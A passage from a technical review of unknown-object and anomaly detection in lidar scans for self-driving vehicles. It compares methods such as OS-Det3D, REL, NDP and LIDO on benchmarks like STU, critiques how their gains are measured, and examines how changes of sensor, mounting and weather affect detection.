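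In one nuScenes test, the unknown classes were truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, traffic cone and debris. OS-Det3D recovered 31.8% of these objects, averaged over the four nuScenes distance limits, with an AP of 4.2%. BEVFormer trained with the true labels recovered 52.3%, with an AP of 42.6%. On known classes, OS-Det3D's mAP was 43.4%, compared with 43.1% for the original detector. The lidar network alone recovered 56.4% of the unknown objects, which means the camera detector missed many of the objects that lidar found.

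He and colleagues also tested the lidar network on KITTI with the same unknown classes as Cen and colleagues. The table gives their figures in per cent.

| Method | Recall, unknown | AP, unknown | mAP, known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping leftover points, adapted to boxes | 31.0 | 1.1 | 65.9 |
| Distance sum and clustering | 50.0 | 9.7 | 66.8 |
| Lidar network of OS-Det3D | 74.4 | 3.0 | 74.5 |
| Same, with known objects removed using true labels | 74.4 | 33.2 | 74.5 |
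| SECOND trained with labels for vans and trucks | 94.3 | 76.4 | 72.6 |

The lidar network's claimed lead over the distance-sum method is 23.5 points in AP (33.2% versus 9.7%), but its score relies on true labels to remove the known objects, and a vehicle has no such labels. Without them, the network's AP is 3.0%, less than a third of the older method's. It finds most vans and trucks but can't distinguish them from everything else it boxes.

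### Using motion across scans

Anything that moves independently on a road is probably an object, whatever its shape. Several groups have used motion to make training boxes without human labels. Their programs cluster the points in each scan, correct for the vehicle's own motion, and link clusters over time with a Kalman filter, which predicts each cluster's next position from its estimated speed. The clusters that move become training examples for a detector.

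Linking requires a sequence of scans because an object often moves too little between two scans to measure. A person walking at 1 metre per second moves 5 centimetres between scans at 20 scans per second, while neighbouring points from the nuScenes lidar are 12 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres. After two seconds, the person has moved 2 metres. Stationary objects can also appear to move. If the visible part of a parked lorry grows from 2 to 6 metres in a second as the vehicle carrying the lidar drives past, the centre of the lorry's points shifts by 2 metres, so the lorry appears to move at the speed of a brisk walk.

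The main weakness of detectors trained only on moving clusters is that they don't learn to box objects that never move, such as a mattress in the lane, a lost tyre or a fallen branch. *UNION* (2024) reduces the problem for parked cars by also using appearance, so its training boxes include stationary objects that could move as well as moving ones. Appearance helps here because parked cars resemble cars that drive, whereas a mattress doesn't resemble anything in traffic. The evaluation doesn't test whether *UNION* finds objects like the mattress, because it counts only the eight nuScenes classes of mobile objects.

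Motion would work better as an additional source of boxes than as the only one. Wong and colleagues suggest using motion in future work to separate moving objects.

### Unknown objects in the training scans

These methods may recognise their "unknown" objects partly because the training scans contained objects of the same kind, unlabelled or under another name. If so, they would still miss a novel hazard. This objection applies most directly to OS-Det3D, whose training scans contain unlabelled trucks and buses. The method uses some of them as examples of "unknown" and is then tested on trucks and buses. Top-5 labelling has the same weakness.

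Wong and colleagues also treat unlabelled points in the training drives as unknown. Their Rare4D test gives some evidence against the objection, since recall fell by only about five percentage points for objects chosen for their rarity. But the training drives may still have contained tractors or forklifts.

OWL gives stronger evidence for the objection. On SemanticKITTI, where the "other" points in the test set come from classes that were also used to train the "other" category, the overlap between predicted and true "other" points was 56.9%. On KITTI-360, which adds new classes, it fell to 11.4%. The average overlap for known classes fell much less, from 79.8% to 65.3%, so the change of district can't easily explain the whole drop for "other".

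Chakravarthy and colleagues also tried training "other" on only the rarest classes. Recall of unknown objects in KITTI-360 fell from 45.1% to 26.8%, and they conclude that a broader catch-all class generalises better. However, the two tests have different unknown objects. In the broader version, the network trains on poles, traffic signs, bicycles and motorcycles as "other", and these classes also count as unknown in the test. In the narrower version they are known classes, and the remaining unknown objects are things such as buses, rubbish bins and vending machines. The 26.8% is therefore closer to OWL's recall on new kinds of object, and the comparison can't show which training works better for them.

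Choi and colleagues delete the points of all other labelled classes, including Misc, from the training scans so that the detector doesn't learn to treat those objects as background. The operator of a road fleet can't do this for objects that nobody has labelled.

### Why recall and AUROC disagree

AUROC can be misleading when a detector misses objects, as the results for SECOND before the extra training show. The two groups with the lowest AUROC, furniture and KITTI Misc, have the highest recall. For animals, AUROC is 90.7%, but the detector placed a reasonable box around only 2.1% of them.

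The matching rule probably explains much of this. If no box overlaps an object, Choi and colleagues match the object to the nearest remaining box and use that box's score. They allow 500 boxes per scan, most of which almost certainly contain no object and have low class scores. A missed dog can therefore be given the score of a box on empty road. Because that score suggests something unfamiliar, the test counts the dog as correctly distinguished from a car. Benchmarks that discard unmatched objects avoid this flaw, but their results leave out missed objects.

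Recall has the opposite weakness, because extra boxes can raise it but never lower it. If a scan contains one unknown object, a single box out of 500 can be enough to find it. Recall also depends on the required overlap. With the same boxes, SECOND's recall for KITTI Misc is 69.7% at an overlap of 0.1 and 9.3% at 0.4. OWL's recall of 45.1% is based on overlap between sets of points, and OS-Det3D's 31.8% on distances between box centres, so the two figures may not be comparable.

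AP for unknown objects is so low for most of these methods because it counts both misses and false alarms. Gaps in the labels can lower it further.

None of these figures can be converted into an AUROC on matched detections. For a vehicle, the useful number is the share of all unknown objects that the detector flags at a stated number of false alarms per scan. The original SECOND can't flag more than 2.1% of the animals pasted into KITTI at an overlap of 0.25, however well its scores separate animals from cars.

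## Scoring individual points to find road hazards

Anomaly segmentation scores individual lidar points, so it doesn't need a detector to draw a box first and avoids the problem of match rates. If the detector draws no box around a dog, for example, the dog may still have returned twenty points that can be scored. The approach suits small objects lying on the road, which box detectors handle badly. Nekrasov and colleagues cite an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014.

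Most of this work uses segmentation networks that label every point with one of the 19 SemanticKITTI classes. These classes include road, vegetation and buildings as well as cars and people, so they cover most of what a box detector treats as background. An unknown object can therefore be defined as one that fits none of the classes.

A planner needs more than a list of scored points, though. It needs information about which points belong together, whether the object is moving, and how tall it is, since a car can pass over a flat board but not a bucket. The system therefore still needs a threshold and a clustering step, which can merge separate objects or split one object into several, as any clustering program can.

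### The STU dataset

Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 sequences with hazards, using eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. In two sequences the hazard was already on a public road. They staged the other 68 on quiet, slow streets. One person put the object down, two spotters watched for traffic at either end, and a driver went past at up to 50 kilometres per hour. If a car approached, they stopped recording and cleared the road. The objects included buckets, chairs, ladders, stuffed animals, yoga mats and balloons. The team went through the leftover categories of SemanticKITTI and nuScenes to make sure none of the objects occurred in the training data.

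Three annotators marked each point as known, anomalous or unlabelled, and spent about six hours on each scene. They marked bins, parking meters and lamps as unlabelled because these objects appear in the training data but the network learns no class for them. The evaluation ignores unlabelled points and any point beyond 50 metres. The validation set has 19 sequences, and the labels of the 51 test sequences are secret.

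Most of the hazards return fewer than 50 points on average and are less than a metre high. The team reports that anomalies make up 0.03% of all points, and known objects and surfaces 36.9%. If the evaluation ignores the remaining points, random scores would have an AP of about 0.08%, so a method with an AP of 5% is far better than chance but still very poor.

Older alternatives are limited. SOD, a dataset of staged small obstacles, has just under a thousand scans from a 16-beam lidar, and Nekrasov and colleagues consider its resolution too different from that of the usual training data. AnoVox comes from the CARLA simulator, which can generate any number of anomalies, but *DriveOSS* points out that simulated scans differ from real measurements.

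*DriveOSS*, from October 2026, is the dataset most similar to STU. It uses the same model of lidar and has 33 sequences with hazards, some recorded at night or in rain or snow. It also keeps the labels of the 19 known classes in those sequences, so researchers can measure in a single test how many known objects a method loses in order to find unknown ones. About 77% of the anomaly points in its test set come from the clear-weather sequences, so a single AP over all points will mostly reflect performance in clear weather.

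### Scores of the first methods

Nekrasov and colleagues tried five methods on Mask4Former-3D. This network outputs a set of masks, each covering the points of one object or surface, and a class for each mask. Three of the methods were MaxLogit, dropout and an ensemble of three networks. The fourth, RbA, gives a high score to points that no mask covers. The fifth, the void classifier, learns an additional class from void points.

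On the test set, AP ranged from 0.11% for dropout, barely above chance, to 5.17% for the ensemble. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute the networks' confident mistakes to the hazards' familiar surroundings.

Sparse data can't have been the main limit on the earlier lidar methods. The best of them had an AP of 6.9% on the validation sequences, but a later lidar method reached 74.2% with the same kind of network, and most of what changed was the training. Sparsity had seemed to be the problem because RbA reached 37% on camera images from the same sequences, though that figure covers only the front and the lidar figures cover all directions.

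### Spare logits and artificial outliers

REAL, an early method for lidar points, adds spare logits to the network alongside those for the known classes. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that REAL trains the spare logits on rescaled objects, much like the rescaled cars used to train classifiers for boxes.

LiON, by Xu and colleagues, makes its outliers from ShapeNet, a library of 3D computer models. It also lets the network decline to label a point, for a penalty that varies from point to point. The network does better to decline when its label would probably be wrong.

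On two leftover categories of SemanticKITTI, "other-structure" and "other-object", REAL reached an AP of 20.1% and LiON 44.7%. MaxLogit on Mask4Former reached 53.9% without outlier training. But REAL and LiON used an older network, Cylinder3D, so the comparison reflects the networks as much as the methods.

Relative Energy Learning, or REL, appeared in November 2025. It attaches a small branch of three layers to the network's encoder. For K known classes, the branch outputs K positive logits and K negative ones. The score is

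ΔE = ln (Σ exp(negative logits) / Σ exp(positive logits))

If the positive exponentials add up to 100 and the negative ones to 1, ΔE is −4.6 and the point looks known. Swapping the sums gives 4.6, so the point looks unknown. The advantage over the plain energy score is that ΔE stays the same when a constant is added to all the logits. A distant car with weak logits therefore looks unknown only if the negative sum is larger than the positive one.

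The loss is ln(1 + exp(ΔE)) for a known point and ω · ln(1 + exp(−ΔE)) for an artificial outlier. The factor ω is 100 because outliers are rare in a scan.

The outliers are pieces of road. A procedure called Point Raise makes them as follows:

1. Pick a random road point and collect all points within a radius of 0.25 to 0.75 metres.
2. Pull these points towards the sensor, the far ones more than the near ones.
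3. Lift each point by its own random height, between 0.25 and 0.75 metres, and label it as an outlier.

Step 2 multiplies a point's horizontal position by exp(−a(d − d_min)), where d is its distance from the sensor and

a = ln(d_max/d_min) / (γ(d_max − d_min))

Without the pull, the lifted patch would hang over the road as a flat slab. For a patch between 10 and 11 metres away, setting γ = 1 moves the farthest point to 10 metres and turns the patch into an upright sheet. With the standard γ = 2, that point ends up at about 10.5 metres.

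REL reached an AP of 10.7% on the STU validation set and 10.2% on the test set. With the same raised points, three older energy losses gave between 5.3% and 9.8%. Training on unlabelled points instead of raised ones gave 1.5%, so the choice of outliers mattered more than the choice of loss. Freezing the original network and training only the added branch, as one might when adding such a score to a finished system, gave 4.0%.

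### Neural Distribution Prior

Li and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, who also developed REL, published Neural Distribution Prior (NDP) in April 2026. It changes the raised patches, the score and the treatment of void points, and adds a learned correction for unequal class sizes.

NDP creates its patches with Perlin noise, which varies smoothly. It takes all points within 0.75 to 1.5 metres of a random road point and computes a noise value for each. It keeps the 30% with the highest values and rescales those values to a gain g between 0 and 1. It then raises each point by 0.4 · g, presumably in metres, and uses clustering to pick the largest connected piece as the outlier. This produces a smooth, irregular hump up to 40 centimetres high, whereas Point Raise produces a cloud of points at random heights. NDP doesn't pull the points towards the sensor.

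The score is called extended energy:

S = ln (Σ exp(all logits) / Σ exp(positive logits))

Extended energy uses the same 2K logits as REL. Its score simplifies to S = ln(1 + exp(ΔE)), which increases with ΔE, so the two scores rank points identically when the logits are the same. Extended energy can therefore help only through its effect on training or in combination with the correction.

That correction matters because a network tends to be less sure about classes it has rarely seen, so a fixed threshold will flag cyclists along with the debris. In SemanticKITTI, vegetation alone accounts for more than a quarter of the points, while people, bicycles and traffic signs often account for less than 1% each.

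NDP keeps a learned table ψ with a row of 16 numbers for each class. It compresses the logits of a point to a vector e, also of 16 numbers, and compares e with the rows:

z = softmax(Q(e) · K(ψ)ᵀ / √16) · V(ψ)

Here Q, K and V are learned linear maps. The vector z is a mixture of rows, weighted by how well each one matches the point's logits. One more linear layer turns e and z into a weight

w = max(0, W[e, z]) + 1

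and the final score is S · w. Since S is never negative and w is never below 1, the correction can raise a point's score but never lower it. It protects a cyclist only indirectly, by leaving the cyclist's score alone while raising those of other points.

On the validation set, the correction raised AP from 58.7% to 74.2%. With the plain energy score, the correction raised AP from 56.9% to 66.5%. A fixed correction based on class frequencies lowered AP from 56.9% to 23.9%. Changing the row length from 16 to 8 or 32 lowered AP by about four points.

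For known points and raised patches, NDP uses a binary loss like REL's, but weights outliers by 10,000 instead of 100. As printed, the formula rewards high scores for known points, which contradicts the rest of the method and is presumably a misprint. The loss needs a learned offset b because S is never negative, so the sigmoid of S alone would never give a known point a probability below one half.

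### Void points as training data

Every driving dataset has some void points, so using them to train a network to detect unknown objects requires no extra data. The points come from real objects, with real shadows and intensities. But most of these objects are bins, parking meters and lamps, so the network learns to recognize those rather than unknown objects in general.

Three methods trained on STU with void points as the only outliers performed badly, with validation AP of 2.6% for the void classifier, 1.5% for REL and 2.1% for NDP. The void classifier also labelled known classes much worse than the ordinary network did. On an STU sequence without hazards, its panoptic quality was 27.0%, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary network. Part of the failure comes from the test's design, since Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately chose hazards that don't resemble the void objects. That choice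 seems fair, because nobody knows in advance what objects will end up on the road.

NDP trained on raised patches alone reached 67.1% AP. Surprisingly, adding void points to the same binary loss reduced AP to 11.0%.

NDP avoids this with a separate loss for void points. If p is the network's probability that a point is an outlier, a known point costs p and a void point costs

max(0, β − p)

with β = 0.9. A void point that has reached 0.9 costs nothing more. With this loss, void points helped, and AP rose from 67.1% to 74.2%.

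The improvement probably comes more from the shape of the loss than from the soft label (a target of 0.9 instead of 1), which Li and colleagues credit. A hard label (β = 1) still gives 73.1%. In the binary loss, a bin with p = 0.001 contributes 6.9, and its contribution grows without limit as the network becomes more confident that the bin is ordinary. In the separate loss, a void point contributes at most 1, so bins that the network keeps classifying as ordinary distort the training less. The weight of 10,000 may have increased this distortion in the mixed version, if it also applied to void points.

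### Working without artificial outliers

LIDO, the method of Mosco and colleagues, trains on known classes only. It has two small output heads. The first labels points and keeps a prototype for each class, which is an average of the features of correctly labelled points, with more weight on confident ones. The second learns to give known points long feature vectors, using the loss max(5 − ‖f‖², 0). The score averages two parts:

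s = ½ · (s₁ + s₂)

The first part, s₁, multiplies the distance to the nearest prototype by the entropy of the class probabilities. The second is

s₂ = max(0, 1 − ‖f‖²/5)

Like ALOOD, LIDO relies on the length of a feature vector, but its loss sets that length directly. On the STU validation set, the first part alone had an AP of 14.8% and the second alone 16.7%, while averaging the two gave 27.5%. On the test set, LIDO reached an AP of 15.0%, although it had trained only on SemanticKITTI's 64-beam scans.

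It is also fast, taking 38 milliseconds per nuScenes scan compared with 168 for a single Mask4Former. But it reduces accuracy on known classes. On nuScenes, the average overlap between predicted and true classes dropped from 72.8% to 60.6%, which would be hard to accept in a vehicle.

LIDO outperforms the ensemble on STU, but on nuScenes scans with artificial objects on the road, the ensemble had an AP of 18.3% and LIDO had 6.8%. *ReinSeg* (2026) refines LIDO's point scores with camera images.

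### The claim of a tenfold gain

NDP's AP on the STU test set is 61.3%, which Li and colleagues describe as more than ten times the previous best. All results below are for the test set. FPR-95 here treats anomalies as the positive class, so it is the share of known points that a method flags when it catches 95% of anomaly points. The last column is calculated from the published recall and recognition quality.

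| Method | Outliers in training | AP | FPR-95 | Objects recovered | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | none | 0.1% | 82.4% | 2.3% | 130 |
| RbA | none | 0.8% | 100% | 24.0% | 1,400 |
| MaxLogit | none | 1.0% | 81.5% | 26.1% | 2,300 |
| Void classifier | void points | 3.9% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 310 |
| Ensemble | none | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% | 200 |
| REL | raised road | 10.2% | 21.7% | 34.0% | 450 |
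| LIDO | none | 15.0% | 34.3% | – | – |
| NDP | raised road, void points | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% | 38 |

The "previous best" is the ensemble's 5.2%. The 61.3% result is about twelve times that, six times REL's result and four times LIDO's. Li and colleagues cite REL but leave it out of their tables, even though it is their own work. Leaving out LIDO is easier to excuse because it appeared at about the same time as NDP.

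The reported improvement on the validation set is 995%. Measured against the ensemble's 6.9%, it would be 970%. The published number fits a baseline of 6.78%, an earlier result that REL's comparison lists for an image method called UEM.

The methods trained on similar but not identical data. The five original methods used SemanticKITTI, a rural Australian dataset called Panoptic-CUDAL, and one STU sequence without hazards. REL started from a network trained on the first two and then used one STU sequence. NDP started from the same kind of network, and Li and colleagues say only that they refined it on "the downstream datasets". The main difference is that NDP, unlike the ensemble, trained on outliers. Outlier training is part of NDP's method, so it is no reason to discount the result, but the twelvefold figure mostly measures the value of that training.

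NDP's sixfold gain over REL, from the same group and on the same architecture, is still remarkable. The last two columns of the table show that it comes from reporting far fewer false objects. An object counts as recovered if a predicted cluster overlaps it by more than half, and by this measure NDP recovers fewer objects than REL and about as many as MaxLogit. But MaxLogit reports some ninety false objects for each real hazard it recovers, which makes its warnings useless, while NDP reports about three for every two, which a planner might at least consider. NDP still fails to recover three quarters of the hazards, though it may have flagged some of them in part. Li and colleagues mention inaccurate outlines as a weakness.

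NDP recovered 50.5% of the objects on the validation set and half that share on the test set. Its AP fell less, from 74.2% to 61.3%, as did REL's recall, from 49.3% to 34.0%. All the ablations of NDP use the validation set, so some of its higher recall there may come from settings that suit those 19 sequences.

Even an FPR-95 of 3.3% means many false positives. In a scan of 100,000 points with STU's usual proportions, a threshold that catches 28 or 29 of the 30 anomaly points also flags about 1,200 known points. The clustering step therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which misses hazards with weaker scores.

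### Where the improvement over REL came from

The correction that gives NDP its name accounts for only a minor part of the improvement. Without it, validation AP is 58.7%, still more than five times REL's. The negative logits also account for little of the improvement, because the plain energy score without the correction reaches 56.9%. The version trained without any void points reaches 67.1%.

The remaining differences between NDP and REL are the shape of the raised patches, the weight on the outliers and the details of the training schedule. Noise-shaped humps may be better training examples because they have continuous surfaces, as real objects do, whereas Point Raise scatters neighbouring points up to half a metre apart in height. A network can learn to detect this scatter without learning much about objects. This explanation is a guess. Training NDP on Point Raise patches, or REL on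 noise-shaped ones, would settle it, but Li and colleagues report neither experiment.

### Whether raised road resembles the staged hazards

Both kinds of raised patch resemble STU's hazards, which are also low objects on the road surface. The benchmark's rules make the resemblance closer, because a bin on the pavement, for example, is unlabelled, and a method gains nothing by finding it. A network could do well on STU by learning only that anything sticking out of the road is an anomaly unless it looks like a car or a person.

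The patches don't closely resemble real hazards. Like the objects pasted into KITTI scans, they have no shadow. Their points also thin out too quickly with distance, because the program can only lift points that fell on flat ground. With a 128-beam lidar mounted 1.8 metres above the road, a flat patch one metre square returns about six points at 20 metres, while the front of a box one metre wide and 40 centimetres high returns about 27. These flaws should make the patches worse training examples for STU, so they can't have inflated the result.

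REL's result is another reason to doubt that the resemblance explains everything. REL also raises pieces of road, to heights that fit the hazards at least as well, but it reached only 10%, and LIDO did better than that with no outliers.

But the advantage over REL almost disappears when the unknown objects are mostly beside the road. These are AP figures for the leftover categories of SemanticKITTI and for the STU validation set:

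| Method | SemanticKITTI leftovers | STU validation |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 53.9% | 2.0% |
| RbA | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| UEM | 61.7% | 6.8% |
| REL | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| NDP | 70.1% | 74.2% |

NDP leads REL by 3 points in the first column and by 64 in the second. Li and colleagues correctly note that SemanticKITTI was never designed for this purpose and that its leftover classes have little variety. But one would also expect such different leads if NDP mainly detected bumps in the road.

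The first column may overstate NDP's performance. The leftover categories are the main source of void points in SemanticKITTI, so if the void loss was active in that training, the network had already learned from bins before it was tested on more of them. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method generalises across datasets.

NDP may make the network worse at segmenting road. On the STU sequence without hazards, panoptic quality for road fell from 71.5% in the ordinary network to 40.4% with NDP. The raised patches are probably not the cause, because the void classifier, which doesn't use them, fell to 38.2%, and NDP's road score hardly changed on SemanticKITTI. Over all classes, NDP scored about the same as the ordinary network (52.4% against 52.7%).

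So the benchmark does favour NDP, in that it tests only the area where NDP was trained. Good performance there is useful for a vehicle, but it doesn't show how NDP would treat a branch hanging at windscreen height or a pipe sticking out from the back of a lorry. *DriveOSS* can't be used to test these cases either, because it counts an object as an anomaly only if it lies on the drivable surface or right beside it.

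Mosco and colleagues built artificial datasets that come closer to a fair test. They inserted furniture-like shapes into real scans and removed the points each shape would hide. One version has shapes only on the road, and the other also has them on pavements and in parking areas. If NDP did well on the first version but poorly on the off-road shapes in the second, it would have learned more about roads than about objects.

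## Scans that are unusual as a whole: sensor, mounting and weather

An OOD score depends on the lidar and the weather as well as on the object. *3DLabelProp* (2025), a paper on labelling points from unfamiliar lidars, divides the differences between lidar datasets into appearance shift (a truck in the United States looks different from a truck in Germany), scene shift and sensor shift. It illustrates sensor shift with PandaSet, a dataset in which two lidars scanned the same scene at the same moment but produced noticeably different scans.

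For image classifiers, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) treats a blurry picture of a dog as a known input, because it still shows a dog. By the same rule, a car in fog is a known object in an unusual scan. The car's OOD score should stay low, while a score for the whole scan should rise.

### An identical car under a different lidar

A beam aimed d degrees below the horizontal from a height h meets a flat road at distance h / tan d. At 10°, the distance is 9.6 metres for a sensor 1.7 metres above the road and 12.5 metres for one at 2.2 metres. The table below uses the beam angles of the nuScenes lidar and an upright panel 20 metres away that is 1.5 metres high, like the rear of a car.

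| | Sensor at 1.7 m | Sensor at 2.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Beam 10° down meets the road at | 9.6 m | 12.5 m |
| Gap to the next ring of points | 1.5 m | 2.0 m |
| Steepest beam meets the road at | 2.9 m | 3.7 m |
| Rows of points on the panel | 3 | 3 |
| Length of the shadow behind the panel | 150 m | 43 m |

The panel returns about as many points from either height, but the scan around it changes a lot. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) measured the same pattern with roadside lidars. Raising the sensor from 1.5 to 2.5 metres hardly changed the number of points on a distant car, but the shadow behind it shrank from 10.0 to 4.6 metres. A detector's feature vector covers some of the ground around an object, so a shorter shadow can alter a car's features even if the points on the car stay the same.

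If a dataset measures height from the sensor, raising the sensor by 50 centimetres also lowers every car's coordinates by two or three of CenterPoint's voxels. Researchers can correct this by shifting the point cloud. *Multimodal 3D Object Detection on Unseen Domains* (2024) lowers Waymo scans by 1.6 metres before testing, so that the road is at the same height as in the detector's training data. This is sensible, but the results don't show how the detector performs when a developer gets the height wrong.

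Tilt distorts the scan differently in different directions. If the sensor pitches forward by 1°, a beam that previously pointed 10° below horizontal hits the ground 8.7 metres ahead of the vehicle and 10.7 metres behind it. Without a correction, a car 20 metres ahead appears 35 centimetres too high, and one 20 metres behind appears 35 centimetres too low.

Beam count changes the points on the car itself, as the earlier comparison of 32 and 128 beams showed. In simulations with a fixed mounting, *Can you see me now?* (2024) found that resolution had little effect on detecting nearby obstacles, but detection with a 32-channel sensor fell off quickly with distance.

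PointPillars takes the maximum of each feature over the points in a pillar, so the result depends on how many points the pillar contains. If a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest of n values averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.89 for eight points and 0.67 for two. Removing beams therefore shifts the features of all cars in the same direction. This would probably raise a Mahalanobis distance, and also the energy score if the logits fall. Softmax scores might change less because softmax ignores the overall level of the logits.

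Two lidars with the same number of beams can still differ in scan pattern. Some solid-state lidars trace overlapping loops instead of rows, so the points on a car form a pattern that is new to a network trained on rows. Intensity scales also differ, and the network takes intensity values directly as input. A surface with a value of 50 on a scale of 0 to 255 might have a value of 0.2 on another lidar. Kösel and colleagues warn that pasted objects can introduce the same mismatch into a test.

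### The same scenes with six lidars

Comparing real datasets rarely isolates the effect of changing the lidar, because the city usually changes too. *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by placing computer models of cars, pedestrians and other road users in real background scans and simulating what six different lidars would record from a height of 2 metres. It contains 14,000 scans of the same scenes for each lidar, half for training and half for testing.

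The table gives CenterPoint's mAP, in per cent, for four of the lidars. Rows show the lidar used in training and columns the lidar used in testing.

| Trained on | 64 beams | 40 beams | 32 beams | 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 78.0 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| 40 beams | 77.5 | 77.2 | 42.1 | 29.3 |
| 32 beams | 51.2 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 43.8 |
| 16 beams | 17.4 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 47.6 |

The 64-beam detector's mAP drops by 36 points when it is run on data from the 32-beam lidar. A detector trained on the 32-beam data reaches only 56.9% on it, so 21 of the 36 points are due to the sparser data. The other 15 are due to the mismatch between training and testing.

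The bottom row separates the effect of mismatch from that of sparsity. A detector trained on 16 beams scores 47.6% on its own lidar but 17.4% with 64 beams, although the denser scans contain more information about every object. Its AP for pedestrians falls from 34.4% to 5.4%. Fang and colleagues' claim that detectors trained at low resolution do comparably well at high resolution is roughly true when going from 32 to 64 beams, but not when starting from 16.

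The number of beams does not reliably predict which lidars are interchangeable. The 40-beam and 64-beam models hardly differ in the table, which Fang and colleagues attribute to their similar vertical angles. They suspect that detectors learn the arrangement of points rather than the real structure of objects. If so, an OOD score computed from a detector's features would partly measure how familiar the arrangement is.

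### Car sizes and roads

The influential paper *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the others. PointRCNN's AP for cars in Waymo's easy cases was 85.3% after training on Waymo and 11.9% after training on KITTI. Wang, Chen and colleagues attributed most of the loss in accuracy between datasets to differences in the cars themselves.

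They then gave each detected car the size of the matching labelled car, without changing its position or heading. AP rose from 11.9% to 77.1%, closing nearly nine tenths of the gap. The KITTI detector had found the cars but kept predicting German sizes, so it drew boxes that failed the strict test, which requires an overlap above 0.7. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 metres long, compared with a 4-metre hatchback in Germany.

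Wang and colleagues also devised statistical normalisation, which resizes the cars in the training scans to match the average size in the new country, then trains the detector further on them. This raised AP on Waymo to 53.3%. When Fang and colleagues tried it on their simulated lidars, the gain was zero, because the simulated cars have the same sizes under every lidar.

The two studies therefore measure different problems. Wang and colleagues used mostly dense lidars and a measure that gives a lower score when the predicted box has the wrong length. PointRCNN also resamples each scan to a fixed number of points, which hides part of the difference in density. Country also affects OOD scores. ALOOD takes the box's dimensions as an input, so a detector trained in Germany might flag an American pickup even with the same lidar.

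Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, came closer to isolating the effect of the sensors on real roads. They collected data from a taxi fleet and a bus fleet in the same region of Japan and labelled both sets by the same rules. The taxis carry a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam ones around the body. The buses carry 40-beam and 64-beam lidars at the front, rear and corners. On the bus data, CenterPoint reached an mAP of 53.1% when trained on the taxi data, compared with 62.0% when trained on the bus data.

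Even this nine-point gap is only partly due to the sensor. Detection was weakest for other buses, at 36.4%, while cars and pedestrians transferred well. But adding the buses' recordings to the training data also raised AP for buses on the taxis' own test, from 49.7% to 66.4%, so the taxi data had apparently contained too few useful examples of buses.

Mounting matters much less when the detector is trained on data from the same mounting. Li, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?*, simulated four 16-beam lidars in seven common arrangements on a car's roof and trained a separate detector for each. CenterPoint's mAP for cars ranged only from 54.0% to 56.4%. Tilting some of the lidars sideways changed it by at most about 1 point. These figures are useful for designing a vehicle, but they don't measure how well a trained detector works when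 it is moved to a different one.

*The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which entrants trained detectors on four simulated lidar placements and had to detect objects from six others without retraining. The winners, Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, argue in *GBlobs* (2025) that detectors rely too much on an object's absolute position, which changes with the placement. They replaced the coordinates with the mean and covariance of small groups of neighbouring points, so that the network has to use local shape.

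Their paper gives scores only for the four known placements, and reports a gain of 1.7 points of mAP on them. It prints an average of 87.9% for the unmodified detector, but the class figures beside it average 88.9%. If the class figures are right, the gain is 0.7 points. The method also needs at least three points close together. Beyond about 28 metres it did worse than ordinary coordinates, so the winning entry switched back to those at 30 metres. The same problem would arise at a shorter range for a hazard that returns few points.

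### OOD scores after a change of lidar

No published study appears to have changed the lidar while keeping the objects the same, then measured how well a score still separates unknown objects from known ones. Li and colleagues, who developed NDP, show pictures of their scores on both STU and SemanticKITTI and take them as a sign of generalisation across datasets. In their forest scenes, MaxLogit and RbA wrongly flag tree trunks. But pictures don't give an error rate, and the two datasets differ in objects and roads as well as lidar. LIDO's test on STU, which moved from 64 beams to 128, also changed more than the lidar.

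*RoAD Benchmark* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a change of dataset with a change of classes, using Waymo, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. It reports that lidar classifiers transfer poorly when unseen classes appear. This result concerns how well a network learns to name the new classes, not whether a score flags them.

The missing experiment could use the simulated lidars of Fang and colleagues. A researcher could train a detector on 64-beam scans without motorcyclists, treat motorcyclists as unknown, and test the same score on all six lidars. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024) thins KITTI scans from 64 beams to 32 and 16 to test ordinary detection. The same thinning would let the researcher check the results on real objects.

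Such a study should report false alarms at a fixed threshold, because AUROC can stay the same while false alarms rise. Suppose the scores of known and unknown objects follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 5% of known objects and 63% of unknown ones. A new lidar then raises every score by one standard deviation. AUROC stays at 92%, because the objects' order by score hasn't changed. But the old threshold now flags 26% of known objects and 91% of unknown ones. With 45 known objects for every unknown one, the share of flags that are correct falls from 22% to 7%.

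### Fog, snow and interference

Bad weather both adds and removes points. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) lists noise, missing points and changed intensities as the main effects. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) found from measurements that fog around the sensor can produce a ring of false points. It also found fewer returns from the ground. *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (2023) notes that spray from a wet road makes detectors report objects that aren't there and miss the vehicle producing the spray.

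*Robo3D* (2023) is a benchmark of such effects, with eight kinds of corruption caused by weather, outside disturbances and sensor faults. It calls the corrupted scans out-of-distribution, although the objects in them belong to known classes. Li, Kong and colleagues applied six corruptions to their simulated scans, using Robo3D's settings. The table gives mAP for cars, in per cent, for an arrangement they call "Center".

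| Condition | PointPillars | CenterPoint | BEVFusion-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5 | 55.8 | 52.5 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| Wet ground | 36.3 | 47.3 | 36.8 |
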